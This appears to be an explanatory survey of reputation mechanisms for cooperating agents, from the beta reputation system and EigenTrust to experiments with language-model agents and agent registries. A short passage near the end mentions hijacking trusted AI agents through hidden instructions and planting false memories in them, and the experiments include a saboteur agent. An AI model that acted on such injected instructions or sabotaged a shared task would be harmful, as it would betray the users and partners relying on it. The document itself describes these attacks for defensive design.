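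The agents played three games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 3 each, two defectors got 1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got 5 while the cooperator got 0. In the second, agents decided whether to join an inconvenient energy-saving programme. In the third, a trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment and could break the agreement after receiving the money. The table gives the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

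| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The prisoner's dilemma results were similar with two other models. Cooperation rose from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

RepuNet is decentralised in both judging and storage. Agents keep their own records and share gossip with one chosen listener instead of a public log. However, all agents are prompted to judge others by the same criteria of trustworthiness, "pro-sociality" and competence.

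Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet relies on altruistic agents that its designers put there. The agent descriptions in the RepuNet preprint, *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), confirm that the designers included altruists. In each game, ten agents are self-interested, and the other ten are altruistic or devoted to the community. In the prisoner's dilemma, half the prompts describe "an altruistic and cooperative individual".

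Ren, Fu and colleagues did not run RepuNet without altruists, so it is less clear whether it relies on them. The altruists alone can't explain the results, because they were also present when cooperation fell to 9%. If all agents played equally often, even the altruists, who made up half the agents, cooperated at most 18% of the time in that condition. By the same arithmetic, the self-interested half cooperated at least 86% of the time with RepuNet. However, defectors lose ties and may play less often, which would raise the overall rate without changing anybody's behaviour. The altruists may still have been essential for starting cooperation, which is the hard part in most of the theory.

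The cooperation also seems to come mainly from direct reciprocity and choice of partners rather than indirect reciprocity. Removing gossip lowers the figures by only two to four percentage points, about as much as they vary between runs. Without gossip, Ana's opinion of Ben depends on how he treated her. She can avoid him after a bad encounter and return after a good one, but she learns nothing from how he treated Carla.

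Gossip may add so little partly because it contains few warnings. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of it was positive, and agents talked most about those who already had good reputations. ALIGN agents were harsher, but only around 40% of their messages about a defection in the prisoner's dilemma were negative in tone.

The reputation prompts could also raise cooperation directly, regardless of records or partners. After every encounter, agents with the reputation module must assess their own "inclination to help and cooperate with others". That is close to an instruction to cooperate, and agents without the module never receive it. Ren, Fu and colleagues did not test the self-assessment without the opinions of others, or those opinions without the moral vocabulary, so the experiment shows that the module as a whole raises cooperation but not that reputation is the cause.

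Without reputation, GPT-4o mini cooperated 91% of the time in ALIGN's prisoner's dilemma, where the prompts called every agent self-interested, but 9% of the time in RepuNet's, where half the agents were altruists. The two games differ in payoffs, prompts and timing. An ALIGN agent makes only four decisions in its game, while the RepuNet figure comes from the final rounds, after cooperation has had time to decay. In a longer run of ALIGN, this model might therefore cooperate less without reputation. A longer run might also show whether cooperation with gossip lasts.

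### Reputation against its competitors

Another mechanism might sustain cooperation better than reputation does. *CoopEval* (2026) compares reputation with three alternatives, using the same models and games. The games are the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by slightly undercutting the other's claim. With *repetition*, agents keep the same partner over many rounds. With *reputation*, they get new partners each round and see those partners' past interactions. With *mediation*, they can delegate their decision to a third party whose action depends on who else has delegated. With *contracts*, they can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

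In theory, the four mechanisms are equally good, because any of them can stabilise an outcome that everyone strictly prefers to one of the game's equilibria. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that they differ enormously in practice. Six models played one another, and the scores run from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Score |
|---|---|
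| Contracts | 0.801 |
| Mediation | 0.695 |
| Repetition | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.227 |
| None | 0.072 |

Reputation scores lowest of the four mechanisms, but still does better than having no mechanism. The low score without any mechanism means that these models cooperate little on their own. Tewolde names GPT-4o as the only one that sometimes cooperates without a mechanism.

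Of the two reputation variants, agents surprisingly did worse with the longer record, even though it showed whom an agent had refused, which the classic theory requires. Tewolde suggests that the extra history became clutter. In their written reasoning, the models expressed doubts about other players' intentions much more often in the reputation games than in the other games, which is consistent with this explanation.

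CoopEval's platform keeps the record centrally but leaves each agent to judge it, and agents have no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour. Tewolde mentions the lack of a shared standard as a possible reason for the poor results. That explanation fits ALIGN, where agents that could post only digits cooperated much more once everyone knew what the digits meant. The two experiments can't be compared directly, partly because ALIGN's populations each ran a single model and CoopEval mixed six. But both suggest that designers would gain more from giving agents a common assessment rule than a longer history.

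Tewolde warns that the ranking applies to particular implementations, not to reputation in general. Agents using contracts or mediators could propose and vote on them, so they had a chance to reach agreement before they played. A fairer test would let agents propose and vote on an assessment rule in the same way, then show them each partner's record as judged by that rule.

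## How is a reputation score computed from scattered and unreliable reports?

The language models in CoopEval cooperated less when they saw longer records. Reputation systems for software usually condense all the reports about an agent into one number, so other agents don't see the full record. That number is hard to get right because some reports never arrive, some are out of date and some are lies.

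### Counting good and bad reports

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start from a standard problem in statistics. Suppose Dan keeps his promises with some fixed probability that nobody knows. Before any reports arrive, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After p good reports and n bad ones, some values explain the reports better than others, and the average of all the values, weighted by how likely each now is, gives Dan's score:

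$$\text{score} = \frac{p+1}{p+n+2}$$

The beta reputation system is named after the beta distribution, a curve that describes how likely each possible value is. An agent without any reports scores 0.5, and a single good report raises this only to 0.67. Using the simple share of good reports would give an agent with one good report a score of 100%, ahead of an agent with 99 good reports out of 100.

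With 8 good reports and 2 bad ones, Dan scores 9/12 = 0.75. The table shows what happens when some of these reports go missing. The spread is the standard deviation of the beta distribution, so a larger spread means more uncertainty about Dan. The last column assumes a hundred times as many experiences in the same proportions.

| Reports that arrive | Score | Spread | Score with 1,000 experiences |
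|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Half of the good and half of the bad | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| All of the good and half of the bad | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

When reports go missing at random, the score moves towards 0.5 and the spread grows, reflecting the lost information. More reports fix both problems. When people keep quiet about bad experiences, as they did on eBay, the score moves further, in Dan's favour, and the spread is smaller than it would be with all the reports. More reports then only narrow the spread around the wrong score. A designer who knew that half of all bad experiences went unreported could bring Dan back to 0.75 by counting each bad report twice, but the proportion unreported is usually unknown.

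The system combines reports from several agents by adding up their counts. Adding is correct only if no report is counted twice, which is hard to ensure when agents gossip. Dan must also behave the same way towards everybody, and reporters must agree on what counts as good. The formula can't replace an assessment rule, because it treats a reported refusal the same whether or not it was justified.

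Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to reports on valuable transactions, so that an agent can't build up a reputation through trivial ones. They mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings from honest sales and from rating each other.

### Letting old reports fade

The formula assumes that Dan never changes. To relax this assumption, Jøsang and Ismail multiply both counts by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new report. With λ = 0.9, the latest report counts in full, the one before it as 0.9 of a report, and the one before that as 0.81.

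In their example, an agent receives 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, its score rises to 0.96 and falls to 0.5 only after all 25 bad reports. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9, the score peaks at 0.91, drops below 0.5 after seven bad reports and ends at 0.14.

Forgetting also helps cheats recover, since six good reports are then enough to lift that agent's score from 0.14 to above 0.5. The weights of past reports add up to at most 1/(1 − λ), or ten reports here, so the score of an agent that behaves well four times out of five will hover around 0.75 however long its record gets. At λ = 0, only the last report counts, much as with the labels in the donation game.

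### Checking the reporters

Jøsang and Ismail also discount each report according to the reporter's own reputation. Under their formula, a good report from an agent with 8 good reports and 2 bad ones counts as 0.57 of a report, and one from an agent without a record has no weight. The weakness of this method is that it relies on good traders to report honestly, when a seller who always delivers may still lie about competitors.

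TRAVOS, a system for software agents that work for different organisations, judges reporters on their reports instead. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, have each agent compare what others told it with what it later experienced. If Ana is considering a deal with Dan, she proceeds as follows:

1. She works out Dan's beta score from her own dealings with him, and the probability that his true reliability lies within a set margin of that score. If this probability is high enough, she asks nobody else.
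2. Otherwise she asks for other agents' counts. Carla reports 8 good experiences and 2 bad ones, a score of 0.75.
3. Ana looks up earlier occasions when Carla's report implied a score between 0.6 and 0.8 and Ana then dealt with the agent in question. From how those dealings went, she calculates the probability that agents whom Carla describes this way really do deliver 60% to 80% of the time. This is Carla's accuracy.
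4. She shrinks Carla's report towards complete ignorance, more so if the accuracy is low, and adds what remains to her own counts.

The table applies these steps to Carla's ten experiences.

| Ana's earlier dealings after similar reports from Carla | Carla's accuracy | What her ten experiences count as |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 7 of 10 went well | 0.54 | 3.0 |
| 2 of 10 went well | 0.01 | almost nothing |

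Carla gains little by exaggerating. If she claimed 800 good experiences and 200 bad ones with an accuracy of 0.54, TRAVOS would count the thousand as fewer than nine. The last row also shows that TRAVOS wastes some information, because Ana could learn something useful from an agent that is so consistently wrong by reading its reports in reverse.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 20 reporters and 101 providers, whose reliability ranged evenly from 0 to 1. Liars reported the opposite of what they had found. The researchers compared TRAVOS with a later version of the beta system that ignores reports far from the average. When some reporters lied, TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the beta system, and it improved as agents gained experience with each reporter, while the beta system did not. Both methods were more accurate than rating every provider 0.5 when half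 the reporters lied, but less accurate when all of them did. In that last case, TRAVOS was still misled less than the beta system.

The beta system did slightly better when reporters made random errors instead of lying and agents had little experience with those reporters, probably because random errors tend to cancel out in an average.

Even a good filter needs a history of interactions to work. To check Carla's reports, Ana must already have dealt with a fair number of the agents Carla has described, and those agents must not have changed since. When half the reporters lied and agents had only ten past interactions with each, using reports sometimes made estimates worse than personal experience alone. The effect disappeared with 20 interactions. Needing this much history is a serious limitation, because reputation is most useful to agents that rarely meet twice.

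### EigenTrust: trusting those whom trusted agents trust

Agents with little experience of their own can rely on chains of trust. Ana may never have checked Carla's reports, but she trusts Ben, who trusts Carla. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, turned this idea into a score for file-sharing networks, where malicious peers answered requests with fake or damaged files. It takes four steps:

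1. For every other agent j, agent i subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones. A negative result becomes zero.
2. It divides each result by the total, so that the trust it gives, written w with the two agents' labels, adds up to 1.
3. Each agent's score t becomes the sum of the trust it receives, with each contribution weighted by the truster's current score. The calculation repeats with the new scores until they settle.
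4. In every repetition, a share a of all trust goes back to a few agents that the designers trust from the start.

Together, steps 3 and 4 give

$$t_j^{\text{new}} = (1-a)\sum_i w_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j$$

where p is each agent's portion of the returned share, which is zero for agents that are not pre-trusted. Wu and Silva's learning agents gave every opinion within range the same weight, whereas here an opinion counts more if it comes from an agent with a high score.

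The division in step 2 stops liars from giving their friends unlimited trust, but it also loses information. An agent that has cheated you gets the same score, zero, as one you have never met, and if your only partner is mediocre, it still gets all your trust.

Step 4 matters because trust can get stuck with colluding agents. Suppose agent A gives B 0.9 of its trust and M1 0.1, perhaps because M1 once sent it a good file. B trusts only A, while M1 and M2 collude and trust only each other. If a = 0, a tenth of A's trust goes to the colluding pair each time it is passed on, and none comes back. If all the trust starts at A, the honest agents' share halves about every 13 rounds, so M1 and M2 eventually hold almost all the trust.

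Now let a share a return to A in each round. The scores settle at these values:

| a | A | B | M1 and M2 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a = 0.2, the pair ends with about 0.19. M1 still gains from colluding, because it would get only 0.04 if it trusted A instead of M2. Trust that enters the pair now circulates for an average of 1/a rounds (five here) instead of forever. A larger a shortens this further, but the scores then depend less on what other agents have learned. At a = 1, the scores match the designers' initial choice.

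### A central choice in a distributed calculation

EigenTrust needs no central server. In the secure version, several peers calculate each agent's score, and a majority vote settles any differences. A mathematical function assigns the peers, so they can neither choose nor know whose score they are calculating. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores converged in fewer than ten rounds.

The pre-trusted agents are nevertheless a central element, and Kamvar and colleagues call them essential. Everything in the example depends on A being honest. If the designers had picked M1 instead, the pair would end with all the trust for any a above 0. They can't avoid the choice by returning the share to all four agents equally, either. With a = 0.2, the pair would then get 0.58. (Equal shares also reward anyone who invents extra identities, a problem that no informative scoring method can fully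 avoid if it treats all agents alike.)

In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, when 40% of peers colluded and everyone chose download sources at random, about 87% of downloads were fake or damaged. With EigenTrust and three pre-trusted peers, this fell to around 10%, and most of the remaining bad downloads came from honest peers' mistakes. They report good results even with 70% colluders, but the simulations assumed that the scores were calculated correctly. They acknowledge that a group with more than 40% of the network could sway the majority votes used to settle those scores.

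Like Jøsang and Ismail's discounting, EigenTrust assumes that agents which provide good service also give honest opinions. Colluders can exploit this by dividing the work. In one simulation, some colluders served only good files and gave all their trust to partners that served only bad ones. The group had to provide about 400 good files to cause 5,000 bad downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when every colluder served both good and bad files.

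Peers shouldn't always download from the highest scorer available. When 20 honest peers did this in a test, one peer ended up with most of the traffic, and newcomers, which start at zero, had no chance to earn a score. Kamvar and colleagues therefore make the probability of choosing a source proportional to its score and reserve a 10% chance of choosing a peer with a score of zero.

### One score for everyone, or one for each agent

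EigenTrust gives every agent the same score for Dan. Shared scores provide the agreement that stern judging needs, but they can be a poor guide if Dan treats agents differently. If he serves everybody well except Ana, his score will be high even though Ana should avoid him. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that agents could combine the global score with their own experience. TRAVOS goes further and calculates everything from Ana's point of view. Jøsang and Ismail likewise regard reputation as somebody's opinion of an agent, and deny that an objective version exists.

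EigenTrust can produce personal scores too, if each agent returns the share a to itself instead of to the designers' favourites. These are the results for the same four agents with a = 0.2:

| Whose viewpoint | Score of A | Score of B | M1 and M2 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| M1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With personal scores, nobody has to choose pre-trusted agents for the whole network any more, and M1 and M2 can inflate their scores without limit only in the scores computed from their own viewpoints. But each agent is again making a private assessment, so agents can disagree. A and B score the network's agents similarly because they trust each other. Agents with few trusted contacts in common would agree less, and a newcomer that trusts nobody has no basis for computing scores.

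### Tests with AI agents

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiated 20 different projects in a row, and each kept private beta scores for the others. A deal needed the support of four agents, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, each agent's language model counted the good and bad acts of each of the other agents, and a program updated the scores with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Agents carried only these scores into the next negotiation.

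In the main setting, with two hard bargainers among the honest agents, the saboteur had the lowest score in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments, depending on the model and instructions. When the models scored each other by their own criteria, this figure was higher for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about 98%, but lower for Grok 4.1 Fast, at 75% to 89%. The agents reported far less bad evidence about the saboteur than good evidence about the others, so the saboteur's beta score stayed near the initial 0.5, while honest agents' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80.

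Recognising the saboteur did not by itself help agents reach more deals. The table shows how often Grok agents reached a deal in a second setting, which had one hard bargainer. The agents' instructions covered what the scores meant and how to use them when proposing and voting.

| What the agents received | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% |
| Beta scores only | 35.5% |
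| Beta scores and instructions | 68.5% |
| The scores from the second row, plus instructions | 66.0% |
| Scores fixed at 0.5, plus instructions | 49.0% |
| Random scores, plus instructions | 55.5% |

In the fourth row, the same scores that had not helped before led to many more deals once agents had instructions for using them. But instructions barely changed how often Gemini agents with beta scores reached deals, so the benefit depends on the model. The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because every agent saw the full public record of each negotiation and none had to rely on another's report.

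*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) applies EigenTrust to language models that judge each other's answers. A judge compares two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and a statistical model turns many such comparisons into the trust each judge has in each model. In a test on difficult science questions with known answers, fifteen models judged each other without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking was only 12 swaps of neighbouring models away from the ranking by correct answers, out of a possible 105.

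EigenBench works without pre-trusted models. Every judge gives every model at least a little trust, so the trust cannot all end up inside a closed group, and the judges had no evident reason to collude. The method assumes that models which do well are also better judges. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that whether this holds depends on the trait, since a plain-spoken model may not be especially good at recognising plain speech in others.

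A single score can also hide what an agent is good at. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) replaces it with a list of numbers that represents an agent's reputation across subjects. How much reputation an interaction passes on depends on its topic, so an agent respected for medical advice passes little to a partner it uses for programming. Reports of abuse can also lower a reputation directly, which EigenTrust's zeros can't do. TrustFlow gives each agent a base reputation derived from its published content and weighted by engagement and quality scores, instead of returning a share of reputation to pre-trusted agents. Whoever sets those scores therefore has much of the influence that designers had when they chose the pre-trusted agents.

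Seliuchenko, who works for a company that builds agent software, reports that several kinds of attack reduced the accuracy of the top five recommendations by at most four percentage points. The benchmark had only 50 simulated agents, two of them malicious, so it is weak evidence about markets where attackers are common.

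## Which attacks break reputation systems, and does decentralisation help?

An attacker can manipulate reputation scores by controlling what goes into the scoring formula, without breaking the formula itself. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, classify attacks by the attacker's goal: raising its own score, lowering other agents' scores, escaping a bad score it has earned, or stopping the system from working. Groups can do several of these at once.

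Each attack exploits an assumption about reports or identities, and central and distributed systems have different defences against it.

| Attack | Assumption it exploits | Central defence | Distributed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False praise | Raters are independent of the agents they praise | Search all trades for closed groups, and charge for each trade | Each agent counts only raters it has reason to trust |
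| False blame | A complaint follows a bad experience | Accept complaints only about recorded trades, and hear appeals | Each agent weighs complaints against its own experience |
| Sybil attack (one party runs many identities) | One identity stands for one party | Check or charge everyone who registers | Compute scores from a fixed viewpoint |
| Whitewashing (dropping a bad identity for a new one) | A bad record stays with its owner | Allow each party only one identity | Treat newcomers worse |
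| Building a good record to spend on one large fraud | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Limit the size of deals | Each agent limits what it risks |
| Overloading the system | Scores are available when agents need them | Keep backup machines | Spread copies over many agents |

A central operator has the advantage when a defence depends on seeing every trade or knowing who is behind an identity. But Hoffman and colleagues point out that an outsider or insider who takes over the operator can do much more damage than one who takes over a single peer. Distributing the work removes that single target but lets ordinary participants tamper with the scores they calculate, store or pass on.

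### Praise, blame and spent reputations

Requiring proof of a real trade doesn't stop false praise, because colluders can trade with each other. Hoffman and colleagues report that users of Maze, a file-sharing system, did this. Charging for trades helps a little. Suppose a marketplace takes 10% of every sale, and Dan makes $1,000 of sales between his own accounts. He pays $100 for what looks like a record of $1,000 in sales to satisfied customers, and a single $1,000 fraud brings in ten times that fee. In a peer-to-peer network without fees, he needs only time to build the same record.

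A system can prevent false blame by accepting only praise, but then honest agents can't warn others about a cheat that praises itself. If it accepts only complaints, a newcomer looks as good as an agent with years of good conduct, which makes whitewashing easy. Most designers therefore allow both and have to decide how quickly a score should fall.

In the earlier example of the beta system with forgetting, seven bad reports were enough to ruin a good record. Such a system quickly exposes a reliable seller who turns to fraud, but seven coordinated liars can ruin an honest seller's record just as fast. Slower forgetting protects the honest seller but gives the fraudulent one longer to cheat.

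CORE, a system for wireless networks, gives older behaviour more weight so that an occasional recent failure doesn't ruin a good record. This also protects an agent that builds a good record in order to abuse it. Giving recent bad behaviour more weight can let an occasional failure ruin a good record, and teams can still get around it by taking turns. Hoffman and colleagues describe groups in which one team behaves well and supports the other team's scores while that team cheats, and then the teams swap roles. Two members of such a group may never deal with each other directly, so a search for closed groups can miss them.

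No way of weighting past reports helps if the first bad deal is large enough. If a seller earns $1 per honest deal and expects 200 more deals, its reputation is worth about $200 to it. A buyer who sends this seller $1,000 in advance needs some other protection.

### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

Whitewashing undermines a reputation system even when its records are perfect. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, if donors help strangers, an agent that refuses everyone and changes its name before each round still gets 5 per round, while discriminators get 4.

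Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much this lowers a population's payoffs. Their players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. In each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but changing names is free.

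If players couldn't change names, they could cooperate with newcomers and defect for one round against anyone who had just misbehaved. But a player who can change names freely can misbehave and then return as a newcomer to avoid punishment. Friedman and Resnick's solution is a system of dues, in which newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. Players of equal standing cooperate with each other.

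We can calculate how often established players must defect, assuming a large population and very rare mistakes. Call this probability d. An established player who cheats gains 1 now. With probability 1 − α it is still there in the next round, when it has to start again as a newcomer. It then loses 2 if an established player defects against it, and it also misses the chance to gain 1 by exploiting a newcomer itself. The dues are just large enough when

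$$1 = (1-\alpha)\,d\,[\,2(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,], \quad\text{so}\quad d = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}$$

If players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), established players must defect against 58% of the newcomers they meet. A newcomer then earns about −0.05 in its first round instead of 1. On average, it recovers about half of this loss by exploiting later newcomers. Overall, players earn about 95% of what full cooperation would give, but most of the loss falls on honest players who leave early.

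Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than always distrusting newcomers. Established players must always have enough to lose by starting again under a new identity, and the least wasteful way to arrange this is to transfer payoffs to them from newcomers. Distrusting newcomers only when somebody misbehaved in the previous round would be kinder, but it helps little in a large population because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

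An entry fee can replace the dues, but because people value money differently, a fee high enough to deter wealthy players from cheating can keep poor players out. In Friedman and Resnick's example, wealthy players care a hundredth as much about a fee as poor ones. With α = 0.1, the fee has to be at least 111 to stop a wealthy player from cheating and re-entering, but poor players will pay at most 10, the total they can expect to earn.

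Friedman and Resnick instead favour giving each person one name per community for life. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the new name without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary knows that Ana has a name, but not which one. Others can refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacks a signed name, so honest newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment until they are trusted. This centralises only the decision about whether a person already has a name, and leaves judging and record-keeping to the community.

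Letting agents hide parts of a record may be as harmful as letting them abandon it. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studies players who choose whether to disclose signals about their past actions. "Folk theorems" show that patient players in repeated games can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including cooperation. The paper proves an "anti-folk theorem" for its setting when players are sufficiently long-lived.

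### Why an impartial score can't stop Sybil attacks

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful symmetric scoring rule can resist Sybil attacks. In Traupman's wording, a symmetric rule gives scores that don't change when we relabel the agents. The scores depend only on the pattern of reports, not on who made them.

Suppose Ana has the highest score in a network and Dan a lower one. Dan registers a fake copy of every agent, including himself, and has the copies report on each other exactly as the originals did. The network now has two identical halves. A symmetric rule can't tell them apart, so the fake Ana gets the same score as the real one. Dan now controls an identity with the joint highest score, without helping anyone. The only symmetric rules that avoid this problem give everyone the same score.

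Scoring from a fixed viewpoint breaks the symmetry. Suppose Ana scores each agent by how much trust can flow from her to that agent, with a limit on each link. She trusts Ben up to 3 and Carla up to 2, and each of them trusts Dan up to 1, so at most 2 units can reach Dan. If Dan creates a thousand identities that trust each other without limit, any trust they receive from Ana still has to pass through the links from Ben and Carla to Dan, so none of them can score above 2, and Dan's own score doesn't rise.

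But each of the thousand identities may score 2. If a score of 2 entitles an agent to one free download, Dan can claim a thousand. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) propose stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for resisting such attacks in networks where agents do work for one another. One remedy is to deduct trust as agents use it. After two downloads, the links from Ben and Carla would be used up, and the other identities would get nothing.

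A fixed viewpoint is necessary for resisting Sybil attacks, but not sufficient. EigenTrust measures trust from a few agents chosen by its designers, yet a colluding pair still gained by praising each other. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) aims to tolerate Sybil attacks by limiting what attackers can gain, rather than prevent them entirely.

Decentralisation helps here because each agent can score others from its own viewpoint without anyone checking identities. The drawback is that agents can then disagree about Dan, as they can with EigenTrust's personal scores.

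### Paying for honest reports

All these defences work better if agents report honestly. Hasan, Brunie and Bertino (2020), in *Privacy Preserving Reputation Systems based on Blockchain and other Cryptographic Building Blocks*, say that an accurate score requires truthful feedback, which users can hesitate to give. Paying for reports would produce more of them, but they wouldn't necessarily be honest, since the operator usually can't observe what happened.

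It can instead compare reports. In peer prediction, the operator pays Ana according to how her report about a seller compares with a report from another buyer, Carla. Suppose 95% of sellers are reliable and satisfy 90% of their buyers, while the rest satisfy 10%. If the operator pays 1 whenever two reports match, a satisfied buyer earns more on average by reporting honestly. A dissatisfied buyer earns more by lying, because there is still a 64% chance that the other buyer was satisfied.

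The operator can correct this by paying 3 when two complaints match and 1 when two favourable reports match. These are the expected payments if the other buyer is honest:

| Ana's experience | Pay for a favourable report | Pay for a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Bad | 0.64 | 1.07 |

Honest reporting now pays best in both cases, earning 0.92 on average. But if Ana and Carla agree to always complain, they earn 3 each time, so the payment meant to encourage honest complaints also makes slander profitable.

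Pairing reports at random makes collusion harder, because colluders get the full benefit only when the operator compares one colluder's report with another's. At these payments, colluders earn more by always complaining than by reporting honestly once they file more than about 16% of the reports on a seller. A small group of friends would rarely reach that share for a popular seller, but somebody with unlimited free identities easily could. Rewards for honesty therefore depend on the same limits on identities as the scores do.

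A central operator can choose the pairs secretly and check for accounts that always agree. Peers can also draw pairs at random, but they need a method that no participant can predict or influence. Hiding who wrote each report to protect raters from retaliation makes it harder to notice that the same accounts keep agreeing.

### Reputation registries for AI agents

People who run AI agents can create new identities much faster than human traders can. sphelps's blog series *From Social Brains to Agent Societies* describes many proposals for agent reputation as theoretical or still at the pilot stage. One proposal, ERC-8004, uses the Ethereum blockchain, a public database that many computers maintain together. It has three registries, which record agents' identities, feedback about them, and the results of independent checks on their work.

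A shared record of this kind separates storage from scoring, so no single company has to own the data and each reader can decide which raters to trust. Readers can then score from a fixed viewpoint. But a website that averages all the feedback and shows everyone the result is using a symmetric rule, which the attacker with the copied network can beat. Putting reports on a blockchain prevents people from altering them later, but doesn't make them true. Likewise, the registry of checks is only as reliable as the people or programs that do the checking.

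Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) point out in *Dissociative Identity* that ERC-8004 ties an agent's identity to a wallet address, which is an account on the blockchain. The operator can replace the program behind the address, and the new program inherits the old one's reputation. This problem would remain even if every report were honest.

### Who earned the score?

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation can't work for language-model agents because they have no stable identity. An agent combines a model, instructions, tools and a memory, and its operator can change any of these without changing the agent's name. Even an instruction to play a different character can change its behaviour considerably. They borrow the term "dissociative" from dissociative identity disorder. In cases involving the disorder, courts have struggled to decide which personality is responsible for an act.

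They describe three ways to exploit this:

- An operator can earn a good record with one configuration and then swap in another.
- It can abandon a damaged name and start the same agent under a new one.
- It can copy a trusted agent, modify the copy and benefit from the resemblance.

The first is the most serious for a reputation system. The second is ordinary whitewashing, although software makes it faster. The third fools people who judge an agent by its resemblance to another, but a system based on records would still treat the copy as a newcomer.

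Agents can also build a good record in hours by completing thousands of small jobs, then exploit it in one valuable deal. Outsiders can exploit a trusted agent's record too, by hiding malicious instructions in what the agent reads and taking control of it. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents, with a 98.2% success rate.

Their conclusion that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents goes too far, partly because they overstate the two theorems they rely on. They say Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses when new names are free, but the dues equilibrium preserves about 95% of the benefits of cooperation when players stay for ten rounds. They also claim that no Sybil-proof scoring rule can exist for language-model agents, but Cheng and Friedman's result rules out only symmetric rules.

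An agent whose model doesn't change after training can still respond to the threat of punishment if the threat appears in its instructions, even if it forgets past punishments. Hu and colleagues also argue that punishment can't deter such an agent, but in the ALIGN experiments, gossip made agents much more helpful although their models stayed the same. Reputation can also work without the agent suffering from a bad one. In the evolutionary models, bad reputations lower payoffs, so others stop copying the strategies that earned them. Operators can have the same effect by dropping configurations that lose business.

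However, Hu and colleagues rightly object that RepuNet's experiments keep agents' identities and configurations fixed, and the same is true of ALIGN's. These experiments show that language-model agents can respond to reputation, but they do not show that a good record remains informative when an operator can change the agent behind it.

If a beta reputation system gives older reports less weight, a few bad reports are enough to expose an agent that starts cheating after a swap, although Hu and colleagues criticise the system for assuming that behaviour follows a fixed probability. Waiting for those reports may be acceptable when agents trade small jobs, but it is useless if the first job after the swap is worth more than all the earlier ones together.

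### Attaching the record to the operator

One response is to attach reputation to whoever controls the agent. The record then stays with that party when it swaps the model, and it loses business if the new model behaves badly. The blog series by sphelps describes registries that list who created an agent and who authorised it to act. It also describes services that link agents to verified humans, for instance through iris scans or vouching by people who know them. Like Friedman and Resnick's lifetime names, these services can limit how many identities a person gets without revealing who the person is.

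Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, whose operators can bear the consequences. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the end of the chain may be blamed for something they had little control over. Some agents may have no responsible owner, such as those created by other agents or those abandoned but still running.

Other agents can demand payment in advance from ownerless agents, though, or refuse to deal with them, just as Friedman and Resnick's players refuse anyone without a signed name. This excludes some harmless agents, but it gives agents and their developers a reason to find somebody willing to take responsibility for them. Long chains are harder, because agents would need to record who authorised each step and agree on how to divide the blame.

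An operator's record can also hide a bad agent. If a company runs 1,000 agents that do equal amounts of work and one of them always cheats, the company's rate of bad reports rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Users therefore also need records for individual agents, linked to the operator so that it can't discard bad agents without consequence.

### Requiring a deposit

Another defence is to make each agent pay a deposit that it loses if it is penalised for cheating. If a fraud would gain $1,000 and has a 50% chance of being penalised, the deposit must be more than $2,000 to make the fraud unprofitable on average. Honest agents get the deposit back, so it costs them less than an entry fee of the same size, but they still need enough money to set aside.

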